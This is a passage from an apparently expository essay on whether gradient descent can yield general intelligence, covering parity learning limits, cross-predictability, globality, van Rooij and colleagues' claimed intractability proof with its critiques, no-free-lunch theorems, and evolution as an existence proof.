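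Abbe and Sandon also describe a network whose designer doesn't need to know which algorithm suits the task, only an upper limit on the examples and time required. The network tries every sufficiently short program on the same examples, tests the results on new ones and keeps the best. But the programs can be at most log log n bits long for inputs of n bits. For a billion-bit input that is about five bits, too short for any useful program, so the guarantee matters only for unimaginably long inputs.

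The basic construction is also impractical because it needs at least 10⁷⁹ memory units, although Abbe and Sandon say a different activation function would reduce this minimum to about 1,000.

The theorem has little bearing on ordinary training, which starts from random weights. Here the designer has wired a complete learning algorithm into the network in advance, and gradient descent only writes to its memory. The theorem also assumes that an efficient learner exists, which van Rooij and colleagues deny for human-like behaviour. But anyone who accepts that some efficient algorithm could learn to be generally intelligent from examples can rule out gradient descent only for particular networks, starting weights or versions of the procedure.

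### A simple rule that training misses

Parity is the standard example of such a limited failure. Each input is a list of bits, written as +1 or −1. Someone secretly picks some of the places in the list, and the right answer is the product of the bits in those places. If the secret places are 1, 3 and 4, the input (+1, −1, −1, +1, −1) has the answer (+1) × (−1) × (+1) = −1. The learner sees inputs with their answers and has to predict the answers to new inputs.

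The secret set is easy to find with algebra. Each example gives one linear equation about which places are in the set. With 50 bits, a little over 50 examples are usually enough to find the whole set by Gaussian elimination, the standard method, which people learn in school as solving simultaneous equations. Abbe and Sandon's specially wired network can use a similar method. For 50 bits it would need 2,550 bits of memory for the examples, a small counter, and about 100 examples.

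Ordinary training does badly at learning to tell whether a count is even or odd. In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) generated grids of 169 squares, each square coloured black or white at random, and trained a network to tell whether the number of black squares was even or odd. The network had three hidden layers of 128 units and random starting weights. It learned the 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones.

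In a parity problem, a nearly correct answer scores no better than a wrong one. Suppose the right answer is the product of the bits in places 1, 3 and 4, but the network multiplies only those in places 1 and 3. Its prediction differs from the right answer by a factor of the fourth bit, which is +1 half the time and −1 half the time. The network is therefore right exactly half the time, as it would be if it had picked three wrong places.

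### Cross-predictability

Abbe and Sandon measure this property with a quantity they call cross-predictability. It is the average over random pairs of possible targets, F and F′, of

(average of F(X) × F′(X) over the inputs X)²

With outputs of +1 and −1, the inner average is 1 if the two functions always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. Two different parities always agree half the time. The cross-predictability of parities is therefore just the chance of picking the same one twice, which is 1 divided by the number of possible secret sets. For 50 bits:

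| Size of the secret set | Possible targets | Cross-predictability | Upper limit on the gradient's typical variation between targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 19,600 | about 5 in 100,000 | 1/140 |
| 25 bits | about 1.26 × 10¹⁴ | about 8 in 10¹⁵ | about 1 in 11 million |

The last column shows how little the gradient depends on the secret, compared with how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. If the loss is half the average squared error, its slope for one weight is

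average of f(X) × g(X) − average of h(X) × g(X)

where f is the network's output, h is the target and g is the rate at which the output changes with the weight. Only the last term involves the target, and it measures the correlation between h and g. Functions that are uncorrelated with each other behave like perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of g's correlations with all the possible targets add up to at most the average of g². If there are N targets, the average squared correlation is therefore at most 1/N of that. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, give the general form of this bound, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved in 2017.

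Training can't use so small a signal if anything else disturbs the gradient. Averaging over b random examples leaves an error of roughly 1/√b, so detecting a typical signal for a secret set of 25 bits out of 50 would take around 10¹⁴ examples. Doubling the problem to 50 secret bits out of 100 raises the number of candidate sets, and therefore the number of examples needed, to around 10²⁹.

Abbe and Sandon turned this into a theorem about gradient descent with large batches and some random noise in each step. However the designer chooses the network and its starting weights, the probability of a correct answer after training is at most

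1/2 + (J/σ) × (1/m + C)^(1/4)

Here m is the batch size, C is the cross-predictability, σ is the size of the noise, and J is the total strength the updates would have if the answers were random. The proof compares two training runs, one with correct answers and one with random ones. If C is tiny and m is large, noise hides the difference between the runs, so their final weights are statistically almost indistinguishable. Since the run with random answers can't have learned anything, the other can't have learned much.

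This general bound is weak for small problems, since the fourth root of 1 in 10¹⁴ is still about 1 in 3,000. The bound for parity is much tighter. For large enough n, full-batch gradient descent can't learn parities of n bits in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, even if the variance of the noise is only 2^(−n/10). For n = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps and a variance of about 10⁻³⁰. If the answers had this little noise instead, Gaussian elimination would work as well as before.

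The limit doesn't apply to SGD with single examples, because when m is 1, the bracket in the formula is larger than 1 and the theorem rules out nothing. A single example contains precise information about the secret, and a suitably designed network can store that information before averaging makes it less precise.

### Batches and precision

These theorems suggest that gradient descent is universal when each step uses a single example, but not when it averages over many. Abbe and colleagues showed in 2021 that numerical precision also matters. Suppose each slope lies between −1 and 1, the computer rounds it to roughly the nearest multiple of ρ, and each batch has b examples. If b × ρ is less than 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can imitate every method of learning from examples. If b × ρ² is much larger than the logarithm of the input's length, it can't imitate all of them.

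A precise enough average can reveal individual examples. Suppose the network measures what fraction of a 1,000-example batch starts with the bit 1. That fraction is a multiple of 0.001, so a measurement with an error below 0.0005 gives the exact count. Over successive batches, the network can count the examples that start with longer strings, such as 10 and then 101, until only one example matches, and then read the rest of its bits. For batches of 1,000, the theorem requires ρ below 1/8,000, which takes 13 binary digits. With enough precision, even gradient descent on the whole training set can imitate any learner.

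With coarse rounding and large batches, gradient descent can do no more than a statistical-query learner. In this model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, the learner requests averages over all possible inputs, such as how often the seventh bit is on when the answer is yes, and receives each one with a small error. It never sees individual examples. Such learners fail on parity because nearly every average they could request is the same whatever the secret set is. Gradients are also averages, so they have the same weakness. Conversely, SGD with batches of any size can imitate every statistical-query learner.

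Abbe and colleagues point out that real training often uses few digits, so the limit isn't purely theoretical. But with eight binary digits, 1/ρ² is already 65,536, and the limit is guaranteed only for batches many times larger than that. Abbe and colleagues also could not determine what SGD can learn at batch sizes that fall between the two conditions.

### Random starting weights

All the positive results above use specially wired networks. With random starting weights the theory is less encouraging, though some of it is conjecture. Abbe and Sandon argue from symmetry that random weights don't favour any input over another, so if no starting network lets gradient descent learn a randomly chosen secret set, random weights won't let it learn a typical particular set either. This extends their theorem on noisy full-batch gradient descent to random starts. They also proved that SGD with single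 examples fails on parity, for some ranges of step size and training time, if the starting weights and each step are noisy enough. They conjecture that it fails from random starting weights even without extra noise.

Most things people want machines to learn are unlike parity. Abbe and Sandon give the example of recognising objects in photographs. The objects in a photograph are correlated with whether it shows an outdoor scene, which is correlated with whether its top left pixel is sky blue. A random network is likely to compute something slightly correlated with that pixel, so training can begin by making small changes to the weights that strengthen the correlation.

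People don't learn parity just by looking at examples either. Someone who studied thousands of lists of 50 bits would probably never notice a rule that depends on 25 of the bits, but could work it out with algebra on paper. The theorems limit what training can extract from averaged errors, not what a trained system can work out for itself. A language model that had learned Gaussian elimination could find the rule in its chain of thought if its prompt contained the examples.

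### Targets that come in stages

Training can sometimes learn a difficult rule if simpler parts of it are already useful. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied functions whose complicated terms can be built up from simpler ones. Compare these two targets:

x₁x₂x₃

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The first function is a parity of three bits, so only all three together are correlated with it. The second is correlated with x₁ by itself, so once the network has picked out x₁, training can search for a second bit to multiply it by, and then a third.

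With 50 bits, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. On the staircase there are 50 candidates for the first bit, 49 for the second and 48 for the third, or 147 in all. For sets of 25, the counts are about 10¹⁴ and 950.

Abbe and colleagues proved that a layer-by-layer training method related to SGD can learn staircase functions in polynomial time. Later layers of the network combine simple features from earlier layers into more complicated ones. In their experiments, ResNets, a standard type of image-recognition network, also learned staircase functions when trained with ordinary SGD.

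### The globality barrier

Parities and staircases are functions of separate bits, but language models process sequences of tokens. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure for tasks on such sequences, called globality. A task's globality is the smallest number of tokens that together give a detectable clue to the answer, when the learner also knows how often each token occurs. They conjecture that ordinary transformers with random starting weights can efficiently learn to do better than guessing on a task if and only if its globality stays constant as the inputs get longer.

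In the main example, the input lists the connections between 2n points, which form either one loop of 2n points or two loops of n. The task is to say whether two marked points are in the same loop. Any n − 1 connections look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. In experiments with small transformers, the number of training steps rose steeply with n. A model with 10 million weights failed to learn the task for n = 7 or more within 100,000 steps.

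The conjecture remains unproved in general. Abbe and colleagues proved the negative half for a variant of the puzzle with either one loop or three, for gradient descent on the loss averaged over all possible inputs. Their proof depends on random starting weights, and they note that a model designed to focus more easily on the relevant tokens could learn tasks with higher globality.

The choice of training examples matters as well. When the training graphs had 24 connections placed at random among 24 points, a transformer soon answered more than 80% of questions correctly, apparently by relying on shortcuts such as how many connections each point had. But *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) proves that transformers can learn an actual algorithm for deciding whether points are connected. This is compatible with the barrier, because globality depends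 on the training graphs as well as on the question.

### Showing the intermediate steps

Parity itself becomes easy if training includes the intermediate steps. Suppose the secret places are the first k. The learner can then write down the running products

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = y₁x₂, y₃ = y₂x₃, …

until it reaches the answer. Each product depends on only two earlier values, so the globality falls from k to 2. In the loop puzzle, the model can follow the connections from one marked point and write down each point it reaches, which reduces the globality from at least n to 3. Abbe and colleagues found that transformers learned both tasks easily with these notes.

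Kim and Suzuki proved how large the difference can be for parity. They combine the secret bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one result remains. For 32 secret bits, this takes five rounds and 31 pairwise products. A simple transformer that receives the correct earlier products during training learns the parity in one step of gradient descent. If it has to generate the earlier products itself, training still succeeds in log₂ k steps for k secret bits, or five steps for 32 bits. This version needs correct labels for the intermediate products and a filter that stops the model from building on results it hasn't learned yet.

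The test used 64-bit inputs and 100,000 examples. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 secret places out of 64, but only 2,016 ways to choose a pair.

| Training method | Result with 32 secret bits |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | No progress; the output stayed near zero, halfway between the two answers |
| Labels for the steps, but the model builds on its own earlier results | Some steps learned, but the final answer no better than before |
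| Labels for the steps, with correct earlier results supplied | Solved |
| Labels for the steps, with a filter on the model's own results | Solved |

Since errors in early products ruin the later ones, labels for the steps were not enough on their own.

In these experiments, whoever labels the intermediate products must already know the secret places, so the learner receives a great deal of information about the secret along with the steps. For a random parity, this makes the exercise almost pointless except as a demonstration. Training on intermediate steps is more relevant to skills whose steps people have already written down, as in mathematics textbooks, computer programs and laboratory manuals.

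Learning the steps for short problems doesn't guarantee success on long ones. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on loop puzzles with paths of 6 points, and it failed on paths of 12. It did much better when they showed it only the question and its latest note, so that it had to learn a single step and repeat it. With the same approach, models trained on parities of up to 30 bits could handle 50 or 55 bits. In one version of an addition task, models trained on numbers of up to 4 digits could add numbers with 26.

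Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer starting from random weights can't break the globality barrier by writing notes if it is trained only on its final answers, with no labels for the steps. They have proved a version of this for the puzzle with one loop or three.

DeepSeek's engineers trained r1 with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The proof doesn't apply to r1 because they started from a model that had already learned from text, so its weights were no longer random and it could already write many useful steps. The proof does suggest that rewards for final answers work only if the model occasionally succeeds or gets partial credit.

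### What a denial would need

To argue from these theorems that gradient descent can't produce AGI, a sceptic would have to name an ability that every AGI needs and show that training always gets stuck before reaching it, at a point where no small change to the network brings a detectable improvement. They would have to show this for every training signal that people could obtain, including easier problems, worked solutions and rewards for partial success, and for every order in which these could be presented.

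Even then, the argument would not cover specially wired starting networks, small batches or precise arithmetic. Abbe and Sandon's universality theorem implies that, to rule these out for learning from random examples, a sceptic would have to show that no efficient algorithm could learn the ability.

Most familiar abilities are poor candidates for something gradient descent can't find, because they are useful even when only partly learned. A child who knows 50 words can already ask for things, and a chess player who has learned only what the pieces are worth will beat one who hasn't. Mathematics may contain better candidates, since a proof with one wrong step can be worthless. But mathematicians also prove special cases and lemmas, which are useful before the main proof is complete.

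The strongest candidate for something gradient descent might never find may be a discovery that needs several new ideas at once, each useless without the others. People would have the same difficulty, so a sceptic would have to explain how people make such discoveries and why no trainable system could make them the same way.

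## The claimed proof that learning human-level thought is intractable

The limits in the previous section apply to particular networks, starting weights or versions of gradient descent. Van Rooij and colleagues say they have proved that no method, existing or future, can learn human-like behaviour from examples in a feasible amount of time. If they are right, no version of gradient descent can do so.

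They wanted to stop psychologists from treating engineered systems as models of the mind. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so they grant that a thinking machine is possible in principle, but they consider it astronomically unlikely that any system made in the next few decades will resemble a human mind.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof begins with a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build an AGI by machine learning and works under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can draw examples of human behaviour at will, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Unlike the text that real engineers collect from the internet, the examples contain no errors, irrelevant details or sampling bias. Dr. Ingenia can also freely use any learning method. A program that behaves as required is guaranteed to exist, and it may be fast, so the only difficulty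 is finding it.

In the formal version, a situation is a string of n bits and a behaviour is a string of m bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia's computer can store a program of at most K bits. The problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A within that limit such that, with probability at least δ(n),

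Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is what random guessing would achieve, and the proof assumes this fraction is the same in every situation. ε(n) is the margin over guessing, and δ(n) is the probability that the learning method works. Both can be small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

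Suppose each situation is encoded in 100 bits and each behaviour in 10, giving 1,024 possible behaviours, of which 64 are human-like in any given situation. Random guessing then succeeds 6.25% of the time. If ε and δ are both 1/n², Dr. Ingenia needs a program that succeeds 6.26% of the time, and the method has to find one only once in 10,000 attempts.

Nobody would call such a program an AGI. The bar is deliberately low, because if meeting it is infeasible, a real project with worse data and a harder goal must be infeasible too.

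### The reduction

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be NP-hard in 2022. The solver receives a number k and a source of examples, each consisting of n bits and a yes-or-no label. The source is guaranteed to be of one of two kinds. Either some fast program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length, however slow, beats coin-flipping by more than

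1/2^(n^(1−c))

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. The solver has to say which kind it is. If c is 1/2 and n is 10,000, the permitted margin is about 1 in 10³⁰. The two kinds of source could hardly be further apart, but telling them apart is still intractable, on the usual assumption about NP-hard problems.

Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues show how to solve Perfect-vs-Chance with it:

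1. Treat the source's strings of bits as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Run Dr. Ingenia's method on examples from the source to get a program.
3. Test that program on fresh examples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If the best program clearly beats coin-flipping, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

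If the source is unpredictable, no program of the permitted length can pass the test, whatever method produced it. If a perfect program exists, Dr. Ingenia's method will occasionally find a program that does at least slightly better than chance. If it does so once in 100 runs, and its successful programs score 51%, the probability that 500 runs all fail is about 0.7%. A million fresh examples are enough to distinguish 51% from 50%, because the random error in the score is about 0.05 percentage points.

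All of this takes polynomial time, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning is too, and call this result the Ingenia Theorem. The technique is standard in computer science, and the result looks sound as a statement about the formal problem.

### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that existing AI systems do not contradict their proof. Engineers produced these systems either with fast procedures or by stopping slow ones early, so none of them can have solved the problem. The paper calls such systems "decoys", which look human-like in casual tests but are "wrong in exponentially many situations". In their view, people overlook the errors because tests are lax, engineers mistake improvement on the previous system for accuracy, and some apparent leaps in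 ability come from the choice of metric. They cite studies of speech recognition and of rarer features of language in which systems that had seemed human-like no longer did under stricter testing.

They also deny that engineers could get around the theorem by building a mind in parts. If the parts could be made and joined in a reasonable time, that would be a fast way to make the whole, which they believe the theorem rules out.

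The advice about testing is good, but the explanation doesn't fit the theorem's very low standard. Choosing the next word of a sentence is human behaviour. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and one right answer, random guessing would succeed once in 50,000 attempts. Language models do far better than this on text they have never seen, yet van Rooij and colleagues say that present systems don't meet even the theorem's standard. They also say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough, which makes it hard to see what result could count against their view.

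They could reply that the theorem is about growth, so success in simple situations doesn't guarantee success in complex ones. That's true, but the theorem doesn't specify the size at which learning becomes infeasible. If the running time were 2ⁿ steps for situations of n bits, 100 bits would already be infeasible. If it were 2^(n/1000), which is also exponential, situations of 10,000 bits would take about 1,000 steps, and the number would reach 10³⁰ only at around 100,000 bits. People deal with situations of limited size, so whether AGI is feasible could depend on numbers that the proof doesn't supply.

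### Human behaviour is one distribution

The more serious problem is in step 1 of the reduction, where Dr. Ingenia's method has to learn from whatever source the puzzle supplies. An engineer building an AGI needs a method that works on human behaviour, but that method can fail on Hirahara's sources. A method that failed on those sources couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence wouldn't contradict anything Hirahara proved. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves say that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition".

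Guerzhoy (2026) explains in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that the claimed proof does show that, given standard assumptions about complexity, systems like language models can't learn some functions from which a computer can quickly generate examples. This is true, and ciphers already suggested it, but it doesn't follow that human behaviour is one of these functions. His original reply, which appeared online in 2024, pointed out that the same proof would apply to labelling photographs. He now lists that reply as a 2026 article in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the claimed proof.

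As with the training of tiny networks, NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. Finding the shortest delivery route is NP-hard, but companies plan good routes every day because they don't need a method that works perfectly on every conceivable map. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, says that AI and other advances now provide most of the practical benefits people would have expected from fast solutions to all such problems, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. This is an expert's impression, not a theorem, but it shows that a worst-case result may reveal little about the cases people care about.

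The theorem doesn't hold for human behaviour alone. In the example with 100-bit situations, suppose that one situation in 1,000 is a greeting. A program that returns greetings and otherwise guesses at random succeeds in 0.1% + 99.9% × 6.25%, or about 6.34%, of situations, which is above the standard of 6.26%. A single common, predictable habit is therefore enough to meet the standard. Dr. Ingenia would fail only if human behaviour were almost completely unpredictable to any feasible learner, which is implausible given how predictable small talk is.

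The proof also has a logical problem, because intractability is a property of a family of problems, and a single distribution is too small a family. If some fast program behaves like a person, a "learning method" that ignores all the data and prints that program takes hardly any time. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that such a program exists, so a tractable method exists for human behaviour alone. Nobody knows which program to print, but the theorem doesn't address what engineers know.

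### No free lunch

Sceptics sometimes cite the older no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s. As Brcic and Yampolskiy summarise them, all learning algorithms perform equally well when every possible learning problem is equally likely. If no algorithm is better than any other in general, a general learner might seem impossible.

For example, three bits give eight possible inputs, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label those inputs yes or no. If a learner is given the correct labels for five inputs and has to predict the other three, eight of the 256 labellings agree with the labels it was given, one for each way of labelling the remaining inputs. For any one of those remaining inputs, the label is yes in four of the eight labellings and no in the other four, so any prediction is right in half of them. Averaged over the eight labellings, a learner that looks for the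 simplest pattern does no better than one that picks the most complicated.

The theorem depends on treating all labellings as equally likely, and nearly all of them are patternless. With inputs of 100 bits there are 2^(2^100) labellings, but fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs of up to a million bits, so programs of that size can produce only a vanishingly small share of the labellings. The world people live in has patterns. Objects persist, and words mean roughly the same thing today as they did yesterday. The lecture notes *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* point out that AGI has to do well on the problems agents face in the real world, which are very different from a random selection of all labellings. The theorem shows that a learner needs some inductive bias, but not that a suitable bias is unavailable.

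The Ingenia Theorem fails as an argument against AGI for much the same reason as the no-free-lunch theorems. They concern an average over all problems and it concerns the worst case among many, so neither shows how hard one particular problem is. The Ingenia Theorem is harder to dismiss, though, because it covers sources whose labels come from a short, fast program, and finding that program can still be intractable. A reply therefore has to show that human behaviour has the kind of structure a learner can pick up from examples. Having some structure isn't enough, because a cipher has structure too, as does the parity rule that ordinary training failed to learn in the previous section.

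Addition has structure of this kind. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so nobody could study more than a tiny fraction of them. But a child who understands carrying can add any pair after practising on perhaps a few hundred short sums. Guerzhoy suggests that the claimed proof may have been influenced by a comparison between language models and n-grams, which are tables of how often words follow each other. Such tables need exponentially more data as the sequences get longer, and they can't add numbers of arbitrary length, but a network that learns a procedure doesn't need an example of every case.

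### Children, and the authors' later statements

If thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then a child's brain is a method that takes in examples of human behaviour and, within a few years, produces human behaviour well above chance. A theorem that ruled out every method of learning such behaviour would therefore imply that children can't learn it.

The main text of the 2024 paper doesn't discuss how children learn. One possible explanation is that evolution gives them brains already suited to the task. That is very plausible, but it means that children have the right inductive bias, and the theorem is supposed to cover methods with any bias. Another possible explanation is that children act, ask questions and get corrected, whereas Dr. Ingenia only draws examples. This difference may be important, but it would also exempt from the theorem any machine that learns by acting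 and asking. A third possible explanation is that children only ever face situations of limited size, but that is also true of machines.

Guerzhoy raises a related problem for those who believe that physical processes produced human beings. Suppose that producing creatures with human-level language is intractable for any physical process, given the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. Then either the assumption is false or our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt the assumption, and that relying on it may therefore beg the question. This seems hasty, because how fast the required computation grows with the size of a problem doesn't determine how much one finite case needed, and the Earth had billions of years. It is easier to doubt that this particular problem was ever intractable.

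Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest haven't softened the conclusion of their claimed proof. They returned to the subject in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which *Current Directions in Psychological Science* published online in June. In Radboud University's announcement, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij refers to their earlier research and says that no amount of training will bring AI systems even close to human-level cognition, and that at best it will produce a decoy. The announcement doesn't mention the objection about the choice of distribution.

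Guest adds a different argument there. People compiled accurate tide tables long before they understood what caused the tides, and she compares AI models to those tables because predicting what a person would do doesn't explain why. She is right about explanation, and psychologists should take the warning seriously. But the comparison works against the intractability claim, because AI-by-Learning requires only a program whose behaviour matches what people do. A system that could predict people's behaviour as well as tide tables predict the tides would solve Dr. Ingenia's problem, whether or not it explained that behaviour.

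### What a repaired proof would need

A repaired proof would need a definition of "human-like" that a greeting can't satisfy, which means requiring much more than a slight improvement on chance. But if the definition required too much, the proof would no longer be about AGI. A machine might be able to do people's jobs without reproducing the exact mixture of things they say and do, including their slips and habits. Chess programs, for example, play well without making the moves a typical person would make.

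The proof would also have to replace "any distribution" with a family of distributions that represents what engineers don't yet know about human behaviour. Every member would need the features that make human behaviour learnable by other humans, such as a language with reusable words. If the family also contained disguised ciphers, the ciphers would be what made the problem hard. The proof would then have to show that nearly all members are hard to learn, or give a reason why actual human behaviour is. Showing that the worst member is hard wouldn't be enough, since actual human behaviour might be one of the easy ones.

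A sceptic might instead look for a hard subset of human behaviour. It would have to consist of things that people manage to learn and that a generally intelligent system must be able to do. Messages that people encrypt with a secret key wouldn't count, for the same reason that ciphers in general are no obstacle to AGI. If the subset made up only 1% of behaviour, failing on it would hardly affect a score averaged over all situations, so the proof would need a separate score for it.

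Inductive bias makes intractability even harder to prove. A proof against gradient descent would have to account for the biases that engineers can give networks through design, starting weights and earlier training. A proof against every method would have to cover all the biases anyone could build or discover, including whatever allows a child to learn. It would then need actual numbers at the scale of human situations to show that the resources required are out of reach.

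Even a proof that met all these conditions would apply only to learning from examples of human behaviour. A sceptic would need a separate argument to rule out reinforcement learning, which can work without such examples.

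## Evolution and the brain as existence proofs

None of the theorems so far shows that a search by small steps has ever arrived at general intelligence. Evolution is evidence that one can, because natural selection produced human beings without any foresight. Many people who think AGI is possible treat this as an existence proof, an actual case that shows something can happen even if nobody knows how to repeat it. The argument has four steps:

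1. Natural selection produced human intelligence by keeping small random changes that happened to help organisms reproduce.
2. So a search can reach general intelligence through small improvements, even if nothing that guides it understands intelligence.
3. Gradient descent also searches through small improvements, and it gets far more information from each step.
4. So the fact that gradient descent is blind and moves in small steps doesn't by itself prevent it from producing general intelligence.

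In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers made a more ambitious version of this argument: if evolution could produce human intelligence mechanically, people can probably do so too, before long. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two reasons for believing this. One is that a problem blind evolution could solve can't be extremely hard for engineers. The other is that engineers will eventually have enough computing power to repeat evolution in simulation. Both assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck.

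Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the argument more modestly on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI when they don't even understand intelligence?*, they reply that natural selection produced intelligence without understanding it. The same point applies to the objection that a designer must be smarter than its design.

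### What each step can learn

Trial and error could also train the toy network whose ideal weight is 3. At w = 1 the loss is 16. Suppose we change the weight at random by 0.01. If the weight becomes 1.01, the loss falls to 15.84 and we keep the change. If it becomes 0.99, the loss rises to 16.16 and we undo the change. Repeating this many times moves the weight toward 3, as gradient descent does.

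*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) proves that training a neural network by mutation and selection becomes equivalent to gradient descent with random noise as the mutations shrink toward zero. For small but finite mutations, the match is approximate. The proof covers networks whose weights mutate directly, but not animals, whose genes affect their brains only through development and mix during sexual reproduction.

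About half of small random mutations make a network worse, and the rest tend to help less as the number of weights grows. In a network with N weights, a small random change to all of them typically has only about 1/√N of the effect of an equally large step in the direction of steepest descent. For a billion weights, that is about 1/32,000.

Gradient descent avoids this waste through backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works backward through the layers to calculate the slope for every weight. For a billion weights, this takes only about as much computation as running the network a few times. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* argues that under some assumptions evolution approaches the same update, but that backpropagation calculates it far more efficiently.

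Natural selection also gets little information from each generation. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection picks one child in eight, which conveys three bits. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* traces this rough limit to work from the 1950s. *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a post on the blog Fruit of Preterition, combines known results from population genetics into a more general limit of ½ log₂(1 + S) bits per generation, where S is the ratio of signal to noise. If signal and noise are equal, the limit is half a bit.

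In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that gradient descent can learn much more from a thousand batches of text than natural selection encodes in genes over a thousand generations. This is plausible, although a billion gradient values from one batch contain far fewer than a billion independent pieces of information. They also mention that natural selection has the advantage of being able to change how an organism builds its brain, whereas gradient descent only adjusts the weights within a fixed architecture. Gradient descent therefore searches a narrower range of designs, and people currently compensate by designing the architectures themselves.

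### How lucky evolution was

The weakest step is inferring from evolution's success on Earth that such a search can be expected to succeed. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce intelligence. In the other, evolution needs so much luck that only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Either way, every evolved civilisation will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, because planets where it failed have no observers (an observation selection effect).

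Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You know this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so you should conclude that heads is 100 times as likely as tails.

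Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. Tails therefore starts out 100 times as likely as heads, but learning your room number exactly cancels this and leaves even odds.

If the Self-Indication Assumption is right, it strongly supports the evolutionary argument. There would be vastly more observers like us if intelligence evolves easily, so under this assumption our existence is overwhelming evidence for easy evolution. But the same assumption implies that if there is any chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that drawing such strong conclusions from so little evidence may seem objectionable.

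If we use self-sampling alone, the bare fact that humans evolved tells us nothing about how hard it was. We then have to look for evidence that observers would not find on every planet like ours. One source is intelligence that evolved outside the human line:

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | Evidence of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, tool use |
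| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Tool-making, deception to protect stored food |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, number sense, recognising themselves in mirrors |

The ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Selection effects can't explain why several lineages became clever, because human observers would exist even if no other lineage had. Complex learning and tool use are therefore probably not very hard to evolve from a simple nervous system.

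This evidence leaves open how likely the earliest and latest steps toward human intelligence were. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so the origin of neurons, or some obscure feature of early ones, may have taken enormous luck. The step from a crow's abilities to a person's may also have been hard, since we know of only one lineage that took it. But the first species to take it may prevent others from doing so, as people did when they filled the niche of dominant tool-user. A crow's intelligence might also rest on algorithms that don't scale up, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to most other tasks.

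Timing offers a different kind of evidence. Call a step hard if, on average, it would take longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing n such steps in a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets where intelligence does appear within the habitable period T, the share that have it by time t is therefore

(t/T)ⁿ

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have had about 1.1 billion habitable years left when intelligence evolved, so about 0.8 of the available time had passed. If intelligence requires seven hard steps, 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the planets where it evolves would have it this early. With 100 hard steps, only about one in five billion would. So our history probably didn't contain hundreds of hard steps. By similar reasoning, Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

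The physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of our evolution that intelligence is rare. If evolution usually produced intelligence quickly, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually takes far longer than stars last, the few planets where it evolved in time would look much like Earth. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that self-sampling gives mixed and perhaps moderate support to the view that intelligence wasn't exceedingly hard to evolve.

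If evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, repeating it would take an absurdly large but finite amount of computing. That much luck would count heavily against the feasibility of simulating evolution, but not against possibility in principle.

### The cost of repeating evolution

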